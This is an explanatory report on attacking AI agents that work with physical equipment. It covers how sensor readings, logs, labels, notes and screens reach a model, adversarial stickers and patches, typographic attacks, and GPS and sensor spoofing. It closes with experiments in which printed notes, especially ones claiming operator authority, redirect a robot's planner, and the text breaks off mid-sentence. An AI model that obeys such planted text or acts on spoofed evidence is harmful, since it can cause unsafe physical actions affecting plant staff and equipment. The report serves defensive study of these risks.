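# Injection Attacks on AI Agents Through Physical-World Data

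## How sensor readings, logs, labels and notes reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that reads observations, decides what to do and acts through software tools or machines. It is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots. Some agents now work on physical equipment, using gauges, equipment logs, labels, technicians' notes and the screens of control software to diagnose faults, draft work orders or send commands. A physical-world data channel is any route by which information about physical things reaches an agent. Anyone who can alter that information may be able to change what the agent does.

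Attackers can use a channel to plant instructions in the data, which is called indirect prompt injection, or to plant false evidence, meaning an untrue value or statement that contains no instruction. Either can do more harm in a physical system than in an office program because, as the survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that sits between sensing and control can turn a poisoned text into an unsafe physical action.

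### The path of one pressure reading

When a transmitter measures the pressure in a pipe behind a pump, it produces an electrical signal, which a programmable logic controller (the rugged computer that runs a machine or production line) stores as a number. In the steel plant described in *Smart Manufacturing* (2025), the controllers feed a server that uses OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. The server stores each value under a name, called a tag, and other programs can request a tag or subscribe to its changes. The plant also sends changes to a message broker, which forwards them to any subscribed service.

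*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment) into layers. Sensors are at the bottom, followed by controllers, operator screens, site-wide systems such as the historian (a database of past measurements), and business networks. According to the guidance, language models typically work in the business layers, potentially on data exported from the plant. A pressure value that reaches those layers has already passed through several other systems.

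The last step turns the number into text. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters that do this using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models find and call outside tools. When the model calls a tool, the adapter fetches the value from the equipment and returns a structured reply with four fields: whether the operation succeeded, the data, any error, and details such as timing. The success field covers only the operation, so if the transmitter is wrong but the connection is sound, the model receives a false pressure marked as a success.

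In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) puts a digital twin between the equipment and the model. The twin is a software representation synchronised with the plant, and it supplies sensor readings and system states as context. Software then merges that context with a prompt template containing the developer's standing instructions, and the model processes the combined text.

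Different people can change the observation at each stage:

| Stage | Who can change the observation there |
|---|---|
| Pipe and sensor | Anyone who can touch the sensor or influence its surroundings; whoever calibrates it |
| Controller | Engineers with programming access; the maker of its software |
| Data server and broker | Any program with permission to write the tag; administrators |
| Historian | Database administrators; programs that import or correct records |
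| Adapter or digital twin | The developers who maintain it; suppliers of its components |
| Prompt | The agent's developer, through the template; indirectly, everyone in the rows above |

The data server deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because its operators can make a tag writable as well as readable. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), a paper on connecting a language model to machine controls, describes client programs that read, write or monitor controller data. A program that can overwrite the pressure tag can set the reading that every downstream system receives, just as the sensor does.

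Attackers can also target the links between stages. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots run by language models, includes an adversary who inserts fabricated readings into the robot's telemetry, the measurements and event records that machines send automatically. The nearby computer uses the fabricated readings to describe the scene and forwards that description towards the prompt. The threat model also covers a tampered tool that the system loads under a trusted name. A compromised supplier could use such a tool to enter near the end of the path.

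Checks along the way help with some of these problems. The steel plant's engineers can put sanity checks in the controller code. In Xavier and colleagues' system, an operator can disable writes, and the adapter rejects out-of-range values before they reach the equipment. The adapter's checks protect the plant from the assistant, but they don't establish that the values sent from the equipment to the assistant are true.

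### Five channels and who can write to them

What an attacker can alter depends on their relationship to the plant. An outsider has no account or badge. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access. A compromised supplier is a vendor whose product, software or paperwork the attacker controls. Access varies from plant to plant, so what follows describes what attackers could do, not how often they do it.

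An outsider without network access can falsify a sensor's readings only through its surroundings or its radio link. Researchers have done this kind of spoofing (making a sensor report a value that does not match the physical quantity) in the laboratory, and some spoofing has affected systems in real use. An insider has easier options, because changing calibration, controller settings and writable tags is part of somebody's normal job. A supplier could ship altered device software or alter values in a cloud service that the device depends on. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and urges owners to make vendors disclose what these features do.

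A numeric reading has little room for an instruction. The steel plant's server stores strongly typed values, so a tag defined as a number cannot hold a sentence. An attacker can therefore use readings mostly to supply false evidence, although the names and descriptions that accompany them are written text and could contain instructions.

**Equipment logs.** Outsiders are much better placed to attack through logs. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of agents that debug cloud services, explains that when a user's input causes an error, software typically records the input in the error message, so an outsider doesn't need access to the log. The benchmark covers cloud logs, but any plant software that records what it receives has the same weakness. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls at least one log source and wants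 the model to recommend action against a healthy asset. In operational technology, that asset is physical, and a wrong action can compromise safety. Insiders with the right permissions can edit or delete entries, or cause misleading ones. Suppliers write the software that produces the messages.

**Labels and signs** reach the agent through a camera, usually by way of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. An outsider can put text anywhere the public can walk or a delivery goes. An insider can relabel almost anything on the site, and a supplier's label is on the product before it arrives. Telling the model to ignore writing would not work, because the job often requires reading it. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, explain that gauges usually carry text naming the unit, which the model has to read and interpret to get the value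 right.

**Maintenance notes** are meant to be written by insiders, in free text. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) included a task in which models turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, along with tasks built on supplier documents such as safety data sheets. An outsider would generally need someone to copy the text in, for instance from a customer's fault report. Suppliers have a more direct route through manuals and procedures. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) models this route for a maintenance agent, with the attacker placing passages in the documents that the agent searches for guidance.

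**Operator-interface text.** The operator interface is the screen on which plant staff see values and alarms and give commands. An outsider can normally put text on it only through another channel it displays, such as log messages. An engineer with configuration rights can rename equipment or reword an alarm, and the interface's supplier can change all of it through updates. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *InfraMind* that industrial desktop programs have nothing like a web address to identify the current page, so an agent working from the screen must infer where it is from what is displayed. A false screen could therefore mislead the agent about its position in the program as well as about the plant.

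### Why a model can take data for an instruction

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone without direct access to an AI system writes something that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. Its example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a screening model approves the application. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the planted text as influencing the agent beyond the authority granted to that content. A sign beside a pump may inform an agent about the pump, but it has no authority to decide the agent's next task.

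Older software had a related problem that is now largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name, and a carelessly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C explains that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes an order from a fact.

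Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe the same problem inside the model. Trusted instructions, web pages, documents and tool outputs become one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process all of it. Xia's diagram of an industrial agent labels the prompt template as instruction and the plant context as data, but the next step combines them into one input text. The labels are part of the diagram, and whether the model treats the two kinds of text differently depends on its training.

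Developers can help the model tell its real instructions from untrusted text by marking the untrusted passages or by training it to give priority to the real instructions. These measures lower the risk but do not create a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says of delimiters and role labels. David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and would rather restrict what a deceived agent can do.

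Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns from the small model Qwen3-8B. Each turn contained an injection, and a detector had flagged it based on the model's internal state. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

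### A note that gives an order and a pressure that is wrong

Suppose an inspection agent is looking after a pump. Someone tapes a note beside it with an order to close a valve, and the agent closes the valve. This is indirect prompt injection. Now suppose there is no note, but the pressure transmitter reports half the true pressure. Without receiving any order, the agent concludes that the pump is underperforming and raises its speed, which would be the right response if the reading were correct.

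A perfect filter for instructions would stop the first attack, as would a model that never obeyed instructions in its data. Neither would stop the second, because it contains no instruction, only a pressure value, which the data channel is supposed to carry. Detecting the second attack requires comparing the value with another source or with the physics of the pump.

Many of the stronger defences for agents share this limit. They track provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from, and use it to decide which tools may receive the data. Arunkumar and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that submits a remaining life of three cycles for a healthy machine. The call passes because the agent has permission to use the tool and the value came through the proper route, but the value is wrong, and acting on it would mean replacing a good machine.

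Their experiment also supports this. Against a planner (the model that decides the sequence of actions) based on Qwen3-14B and defended only by wording in its prompt, injected text succeeded at a rate of 0.29 and altered sensor data at 0.54. The two attacks differ in more than whether they contain an instruction, so the gap can't be attributed to that difference alone. But there is no obvious reason why wording in a prompt would help a model notice a physically implausible number.

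Both planted instructions and false evidence can arrive as text. A maintenance note stating that a worn bearing is new is false evidence, since it contains no instruction. An instruction can also be about facts. In the "falsify" attacks of Watson and colleagues, the planted text directs the model to replace true information with false information. These attacks were the most successful in their study, and they conclude that language models are particularly susceptible to misinformation. That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the models were following an instruction to change a record, which is a different failure from believing an incorrect record that arrived without an instruction.

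### Agents in use and agents in the laboratory

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, is the clearest commercial case. It walks through industrial sites and photographs instruments, and the company's Orbit software analyses the pictures. In April 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for robots with a new ability to read gauges. The model zooms in on the dial, marks points on it and runs code to work out the proportions. Graesser and Xu report that it read instruments with a 93% success rate using this procedure and 86% without it, compared with 23% for the previous version.

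Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* announces that the model is part of Orbit's inspection feature, and the company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes the feature as already rolled out. Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* reports that sites can receive alerts about the conditions the feature finds. Boston Dynamics also advertises that Orbit connects to maintenance-management software and other systems of record, so a misread gauge can affect those systems too. The customer's set-up determines how much then happens without human involvement. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) tell buyers of the visual-inspection subscription to independently verify its output before basing decisions on it. This is sensible even without an attacker, because at 93% accuracy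 roughly one test reading in fourteen was wrong.

The successor model followed in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports tests on ten types of instrument, now including digital displays and liquid thermometers. It also shows the model directing Spot's movements to fetch a snack, but this demonstration is not evidence of industrial use.

Plant troubleshooting agents are also on sale. A September 2026 press release, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, describes four cooperating agents for chemical and energy plants. One looks for anomalies across thousands of instruments, and another proposes solutions from engineering documents and operating procedures. A third captures operators' spoken or typed observations for the agents to use, and the fourth drafts shift-handover summaries.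 The product therefore takes in both sensor readings and staff notes. ControlRooms says it is live at over 30 plants, but the release also announces the launch of the agent system, so some of those plants may be using earlier software.

Fault-recovery agents go further because they choose corrective actions, though the published examples are prototypes. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built one that uses levels, flows, pressures, temperatures, valve states, event logs and alarms. When something fails, language models propose a recovery plan. A simulation tests the plan, and fixed rules check it against safety interlocks and operating limits before it is carried out. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. The evaluation used two simulated processes, a mixing unit and a stirred chemical reactor. These checks can block unsafe plans, but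 they help less against false evidence if the simulation starts from the same false readings as the agent.

Lin and colleagues' InfraMind operates data centre management software through its graphical interface, as a person would. It first learns the software inside a virtual machine. It clicks each element in turn, uses a vision-language model to describe what changed, and restores the earlier state, so a disastrous click does no lasting damage. From this it builds a dictionary of icons, a map of the screens and a store of plans that worked. Smaller models can then use this knowledge and run at sites without an internet connection.

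Some buttons in such software delete servers or switch off power. InfraMind therefore has a blacklist of risky screen elements, asks an operator to confirm hazardous steps and uses a language model to assess risk. In a test where the task was to delete a server, InfraMind stopped for confirmation, while UI-TARS, a general-purpose screen agent, went ahead. Such confirmation is useful even when an attacker's text prompted the click, provided the operator has another way to see what is happening. Lin and colleagues tested the system on two management platforms, one open-source and one commercial. They mention real data-centre deployments but also list actual deployment as future work, so it is safer to treat InfraMind as a prototype.

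Several of the components that connect models to equipment are also still at the research stage. Xavier and colleagues tested their adapters in 870 trials, all of which used mock equipment and a fixed script instead of a model to choose the calls. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes how to turn machine functions on an OPC UA server into tools that a model can call. Research is moving towards direct control faster than official advice recommends. CISA says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

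### What counts as a successful attack

Experiments on such agents usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurred, but researchers differ over which outcome to count. Watson and colleagues searched the generated documents for telltale text that the injection had asked for and found it in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). They did not track how the documents were used, so the figure does not measure how often a bad work order would have led to a bad repair.

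*LogJack* distinguishes agents that execute the planted command word for word from agents that the command influences less directly. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only if the response materially complies with the attacker's request, so quoting the injection or warning about it does not count. By that standard, 800 of 2,000 attacks succeeded on one model and 569 of 2,000 on another. But they had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, in order to test detectors on hard cases, so these proportions do not show how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Wang and colleagues, who study personal assistants rather than machines, count an attack as successful only when a simulated user authorises the option the attacker wanted, and not when the assistant only recommends it.

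Arunkumar and colleagues consider the main goal of an attack on a maintenance agent to be changing its decision, so that it suppresses a needed repair or replaces a healthy machine too early. They treat forcing a handover to a human as a second goal, because an attacker who cannot change any decision may still be able to stop the agent from doing useful work. Researchers who counted only changed decisions would record that attack as a failure.

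## Laboratory tests of deceived sensors and image classifiers

Researchers were deceiving cameras and sensors years before anyone connected language models to machinery. Many of the early targets were image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier takes no action, so researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the category, regardless of how a car or industrial plant would have responded.

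### Altered stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered road signs, because a passer-by can reach a sign but not a car's software. Most earlier adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them, often in a way people would overlook) were digital image files. Changes to a file can be too faint for a camera to pick up, and they often cover the background, which nobody controls on a street. Eykholt and colleagues changed only the sign, either by subtly altering a printed poster of it or by adding visible stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

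The researchers trained two classifiers to attack. One classified 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on a German dataset with US stop signs added, was 95.7% accurate. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They used the widest angles only at close range and took every picture beyond 20 feet head-on. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the attacker's target, a speed limit, and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. In a second test, they drove towards the stop sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone from about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame.

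| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US signs | 66.7% | No result given |
| Abstract stickers | German dataset | 80% | 87.5% |

Each fixed-position figure is based on 15 photographs, so 80% means 12 pictures. Distance did not protect the classifier, since four of the five positions where the graffiti-style stickers failed were only five feet from the sign. The method also worked on household objects. A single sticker made a widely used classifier mistake a microwave for a phone in 90% of positions.

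These results depended on Eykholt and colleagues having full access to the classifiers and cropping each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers produced the intended speed limit in 70% of pictures on the US classifier and 60% on the other classifier. The classifiers still gave a wrong answer of some kind in 90% and 100% of pictures, respectively, which would be dangerous at a junction.

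A car needs a detector, a program that finds objects in a whole scene as well as naming them, because no one crops its pictures. Lu and colleagues made this objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which Eykholt's group had shared its data. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's group showed that the best detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported, however, an improved attack that fooled a detector without any cropping. *Adversarial camera stickers* applied the attack to the camera instead of the object, which on an industrial site would suit an insider better than a passer-by.

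### Patches that work in any scene

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed patch that could make a classifier report a chosen category from anywhere in a camera's view, whereas the stop-sign stickers were designed for a particular object. An attacker would not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene.

Brown and colleagues did most of their testing digitally. For each patch size, they inserted the patch at random places in 400 test images. They designed some patches with access to the classifier under test. They designed another using four classifiers and tried it on a fifth, to see whether it would work on an unfamiliar model. The patches were meant to make classifiers label images as toasters, and as a control they inserted an ordinary picture of a toaster. The patches were far more effective than the picture. To work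 reliably across all scenes on an unfamiliar classifier, a patch had to be much larger than one tailored to a single image would need to be.

The physical evidence is more limited. In the main demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues did not measure success over a range of distances or camera angles. The patch also had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

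Their explanation is that a classifier gives one answer for a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the model than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still find everything else. If so, the patch would add a false object to a robot's list of the objects around it without hiding the real ones.

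People can see the patch, but Brown and colleagues argue that they may mistake it for art, and that many systems run without anyone checking each image. Defences built to resist small changes across a whole image may not help against a large change in one place. *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a defence designed for patches. For some images, it can prove that no patch within an assumed size would change the assigned category. This proof, called a certificate, does not cover larger patches.

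### What carried over to cars on sale

Academic models are convenient targets, but attacks that work on them may not work on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) provided some early evidence that products could also be fooled. It reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. Because this result covers only one system, it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

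Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from a different popular brand. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the detector version of Eykholt's stickers. Because the cars' software is closed, they designed each attack on two publicly available types of detector and tested whether it also worked on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times by driving the car across a sunny rooftop car park at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

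Every car displayed the unaltered signs correctly. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. One attack failed on all four cars, although its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial car.

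Commercial systems aren't always tougher, though. The two successful attacks had originally transferred between academic models in 18.9% and 46.1% of cases, so the vulnerable car did worse than the academic models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts all the sales of five brands based on tests of one model from each of four.

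The team suggests that a kind of memory may be partly responsible for the low overall rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after seeing it for one second. They kept it there even when the team hid the sign for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had stood. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

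The difference can be large. Suppose a car has *m* chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability *x*. The probability of hiding the sign at every chance is *x*^*m*, while the probability of making a false sign appear at least once is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. If *m* is 5 and *x* is 0.5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign appears about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to assess the Eykholt group's detector attack, which used full access to the detector and succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average. They found that it would hide a sign from a car with memory only 6.6% of the time.

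The formula treats successive views of a sign as independent, but an attack that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. Memory also can't explain the road results by itself, because the one car that the attacks fooled has this memory and the one car without it resisted them all. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software. They also did not test false signs on the cars, so the prediction that those are easier is based on academic models.

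An attack that often fails can still matter outside road traffic. Some industrial plant software keeps an alarm active until a person clears it. If one misread gauge can trigger such an alarm, an attacker who wants a false alarm can keep trying until one attempt works.

### Written words that override the picture

Designing a sticker or patch takes computation and usually access to a similar model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that requires neither. The paper examines CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. Some units inside CLIP respond to a concept in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

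Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on several common objects. Each label named something other than the object, and CLIP often reported what the label named. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls this a typographic attack and notes that it requires only pen and paper. The trials with handwritten labels were a proof of concept and included no measurements of distance or angle.

To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues digitally added text to 1,000 test images, always in the same positions and a consistent style. An attack counted as successful if it changed CLIP's top answer from another category to the attacker's. The most successful attacks reached a 97% success rate while changing about 7% of the pixels. Others were much less successful, such as one aimed at the "piggy bank" category, which reached 36.4%. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these rates don't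 apply to arbitrary words. The tests also didn't include the blur, glare and slant that affect a real label.

People have a milder form of the same problem. They take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. CLIP cannot slow down to cope as people do, and it made very many errors on a version of this test.

In 2021 the attack's main limitation was that it worked only on models that connect written words with visual concepts, but such models are now common. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that many vision-language models use CLIP-trained encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. The benchmark *SCAM* (2025) found that these encoders still make the models vulnerable, although a larger language model behind the encoder makes them less so. It also found that digitally added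 words have a very similar effect to handwritten ones, which makes Goh's automated test more credible. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which applies the attack to a household robot, reports that accuracy across the 99 models in *SCAM* fell by an average of 26%.

Text in an image can mislead a model without naming the wrong answer. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, unrelated words and graphical symbols also misled models, because web images contain a lot of branding that models learn to associate with particular objects. Some combinations succeeded every time.

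Researchers have traced much of CLIP's weakness to a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the model. *Dyslexify* disables the heads that carry written text, which improved accuracy under attack by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack* also intervenes in vision encoders without retraining them, and it improved several vision-language models' answers to questions about images containing misleading text.

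These results are good for object recognition but less reassuring for an inspection robot, whose job includes reading. CLIP lost some of its ability to read, but the 1% drop measures only how well it then recognised ordinary objects, which doesn't require reading. A plant's operators would want to know how much worse the model became at reading the plant's labels.

### False signals at the sensor

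An attacker can also interfere with a sensor's measurement without changing the scene. Most sensors measure a quantity indirectly, through some other physical effect. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, and a common type of current sensor responds to a magnetic field. In sensor spoofing, the attacker supplies a false version of that effect.

**Satellite navigation.** In June 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested GPS spoofing on a 213-foot yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. The team was aboard by invitation, according to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), and ran the trial in international waters about 30 miles off Italy. False GPS signals overpowered the real ones in the yacht's receiver. Through a series of subtle manoeuvres, the team put the yacht on a parallel course hundreds of metres from the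 intended one. Humphreys told Inside GNSS (*GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*) that everyone could feel the ship turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line".

The trial showed that the attack could work at sea, on one vessel, with the attackers' equipment on its upper deck. It didn't measure how often a distant attacker would succeed. UT Austin says the team also wanted to know how easily the ship's sensors could detect the false signals, and Humphreys was impressed by how hard detection was. But people felt the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line, which suggests a countermeasure. Software could compare the course on the chart with changes of direction recorded by a compass or motion sensor that doesn't depend on satellites.

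**Lidar** measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A false reflection could make an object appear in an empty aisle and stop a driverless forklift, while interference that masked real reflections could hide an obstacle. Wang and colleagues cite four earlier studies of attacks on lidar, among wider research on spoofing and jamming the sensors of self-driving vehicles. A vehicle can check its lidar against a camera or radar covering the same area, but its designer must decide what it should do when the sensors disagree, bearing in mind that the attacker may want it to stop.

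**Voltage and current sensors** can pick up electromagnetic interference, which shifts their readings up or down. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in microgrids, small local networks in which several power sources share the load and each adjusts its output using its own readings. It lists loss of service, damage to power converters and reduced output as possible consequences. In the most difficult case it considers, the attacker knows the circuit well enough to make false readings vary as real ones would, so a detector that compares the readings with a model of the circuit raises no alarm.

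Hardening every sensor would be expensive, so Liu and colleagues shield only those at the point where a microgrid's power sources connect. The current flowing into that point must equal the current flowing out. If the protected measurements don't balance with the voltages that the sources report, the controller switches extra resistance into the sources' circuits. This changes the real readings, but the attacker's false readings still follow the circuit's old behaviour, and the mismatch shows which sources are affected. Software then estimates the error in the readings and subtracts it.

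In the main experiment, the current check raised an alarm immediately, the added resistance exposed both affected sources, and the correction removed most of the disturbance. However, added resistance wastes power, and a stricter alarm threshold causes more false alarms. The strictest threshold missed only imbalances of up to 2 watts, but its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 71% as the circuit's properties drifted further from the values in the software. The chosen threshold missed imbalances of up to 3.5 watts, with false-alarm rates from almost zero to 23%. When two sources gave false readings that didn't imitate the circuit, the software could detect the attack but not recover the true values. It disabled those sources' own control and let the central controller take over, which reduced performance somewhat.

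Liu and colleagues altered data inside a testbed of real-time simulators rather than interfering with physical sensors, so the experiment tests detection and recovery but can't show how easily someone could cause the interference. They also tried a watermark, a known pattern that a system adds to its data so that the receiver can spot tampering on the way. It failed to detect the attack because the readings were already false when the watermark was added. Provenance tracking has the same limit, so this result is useful well beyond microgrids.

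### A changed perception and a changed decision

Altered signs, patches and spoofed signals give a system false evidence about its surroundings, like the wrong pressure reading at the pump. Readable text can also change what the system decides to do, as the note taped beside the pump did. Comparing a model's description with the real scene would reveal a misread stop sign, but it would not reveal an attack in which the model read an instruction correctly and followed it.

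The labels in Goh's experiment are readable, but they belong with the perturbations because CLIP doesn't follow instructions, and the written word only changes which object it reports. In an agent that uses a CLIP-trained encoder, the same piece of writing could both cause a misidentification and act as an instruction. Better vision might reduce the misidentification while making a planted instruction easier to read.

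Many plant agents receive only a number, a category or an alarm from another program. Stickers and patches cannot act directly on such an agent's language model, but they can fool the classifier that supplies its input, so that the model receives a wrong category as evidence. Misleading labels can also fool the classifier. An order written on a sign can reach the language model if the program transcribes text or describes the scene in free-form text, but not if it can only choose from a fixed list of categories.

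The spoofing results apply fully to these agents. The yacht's chart showed only what the receiver had calculated, and the people aboard knew about the turn because they felt it. An agent working from the chart's data alone would have had no evidence that anything was wrong.

An agent that receives only the final output may also miss signs of doubt. In one of Eykholt's photographs, the classifier gave the false speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%. The winning category alone wouldn't show how close that result was. Passing on the confidence would help in that case, but the poster's false readings had an average confidence of about 81%, and the toaster patch reached 99%. Independent measurements, like those from the protected sensors that exposed the false voltages in the microgrid, are a better safeguard.

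## Experiments with written text in a camera's view

A misleading label could make CLIP name the wrong object, but CLIP took no action. When a robot's planner uses the camera's view, misleading text can change what the robot does next. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often this happens. Some showed photographs to a model and recorded its answer, others ran simulated robots, and two put printed signs in front of real vehicles. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that control physical bodies, similarly distinguishes between simulations, physical scenes and real robots.

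### Notes on a sorting table

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues set up a table with three baskets for a robot arm to fill. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. An overhead camera photographed the table, and a vision-language model received the photograph with a command. The model replied with the object to pick up, the basket to use, the steps to take and a brief explanation. The arm did not carry out the plans, so the study measures only the model's decisions.

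Every photograph included a printed note. Twenty of the notes were attacks, in four groups of five: ordinary-looking workplace labels, changes to the sorting rule, messages supposedly from some authority, and contradictions of the command. The twenty-first, a control, contained only a friendly greeting. The researchers photographed each note in three arrangements of the table and paired each photograph with three commands. One command asked for a fruit to go in the blue basket, another named a banana, and the last explained the whole sorting rule. They ran every combination ten times on each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The total was 21 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 5,670 trials.

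An attack succeeded if the model's choice of object and basket matched what the note was meant to achieve. Averaging over the three commands gives these rates:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Changed sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
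| All attacks | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Of the 1,800 attack trials on each model, 486 (27.0%) succeeded against GPT-4o. The 1,800 trials were 180 different tests, each run ten times with identical inputs and a setting that keeps a model's answers as consistent as possible. The evidence is therefore closer to 180 separate tests per model than to 1,800.

The greeting never produced a successful attack, but this is partly by definition, because a greeting has no intended outcome for the model's choice to match. A more informative control measure would be how often the models put fruit in the wrong basket when only the greeting was on the table.

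The overall rates also depend on which notes the researchers chose. A quarter of the notes never worked, and without them GPT-4o's rate would have been 36%. An attacker needs only one good note, and the most successful, which was worded as an operator's override, had an average success rate of 80% across the three models. Even if it worked every time on GPT-4o and Gemini, it must have worked about 40% of the time on Qwen to reach that average. Qwen's overall rate of 5.0% therefore understates the risk from a well-chosen note.

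Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only with the longest of the three commands, which explained the rule. With that command, they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o, 38% on Gemini and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues think that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite. But the longest command was also the only one to mention all three baskets, which may have made the wrong ones seem more acceptable.

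One of the notes that claimed authority described the correct basket as out of use. It succeeded in 89% of trials on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini and 3% on Qwen. Because the note was false evidence rather than an order, a model that took orders only from its operator could still treat it as true.

### Noticing a note and obeying it

To find out why the models differed, Samarakoon and colleagues searched the explanations for words that referred to the note. They found such a reference in 99.9% of successful attacks, which allowed them to split the success rate into two parts:

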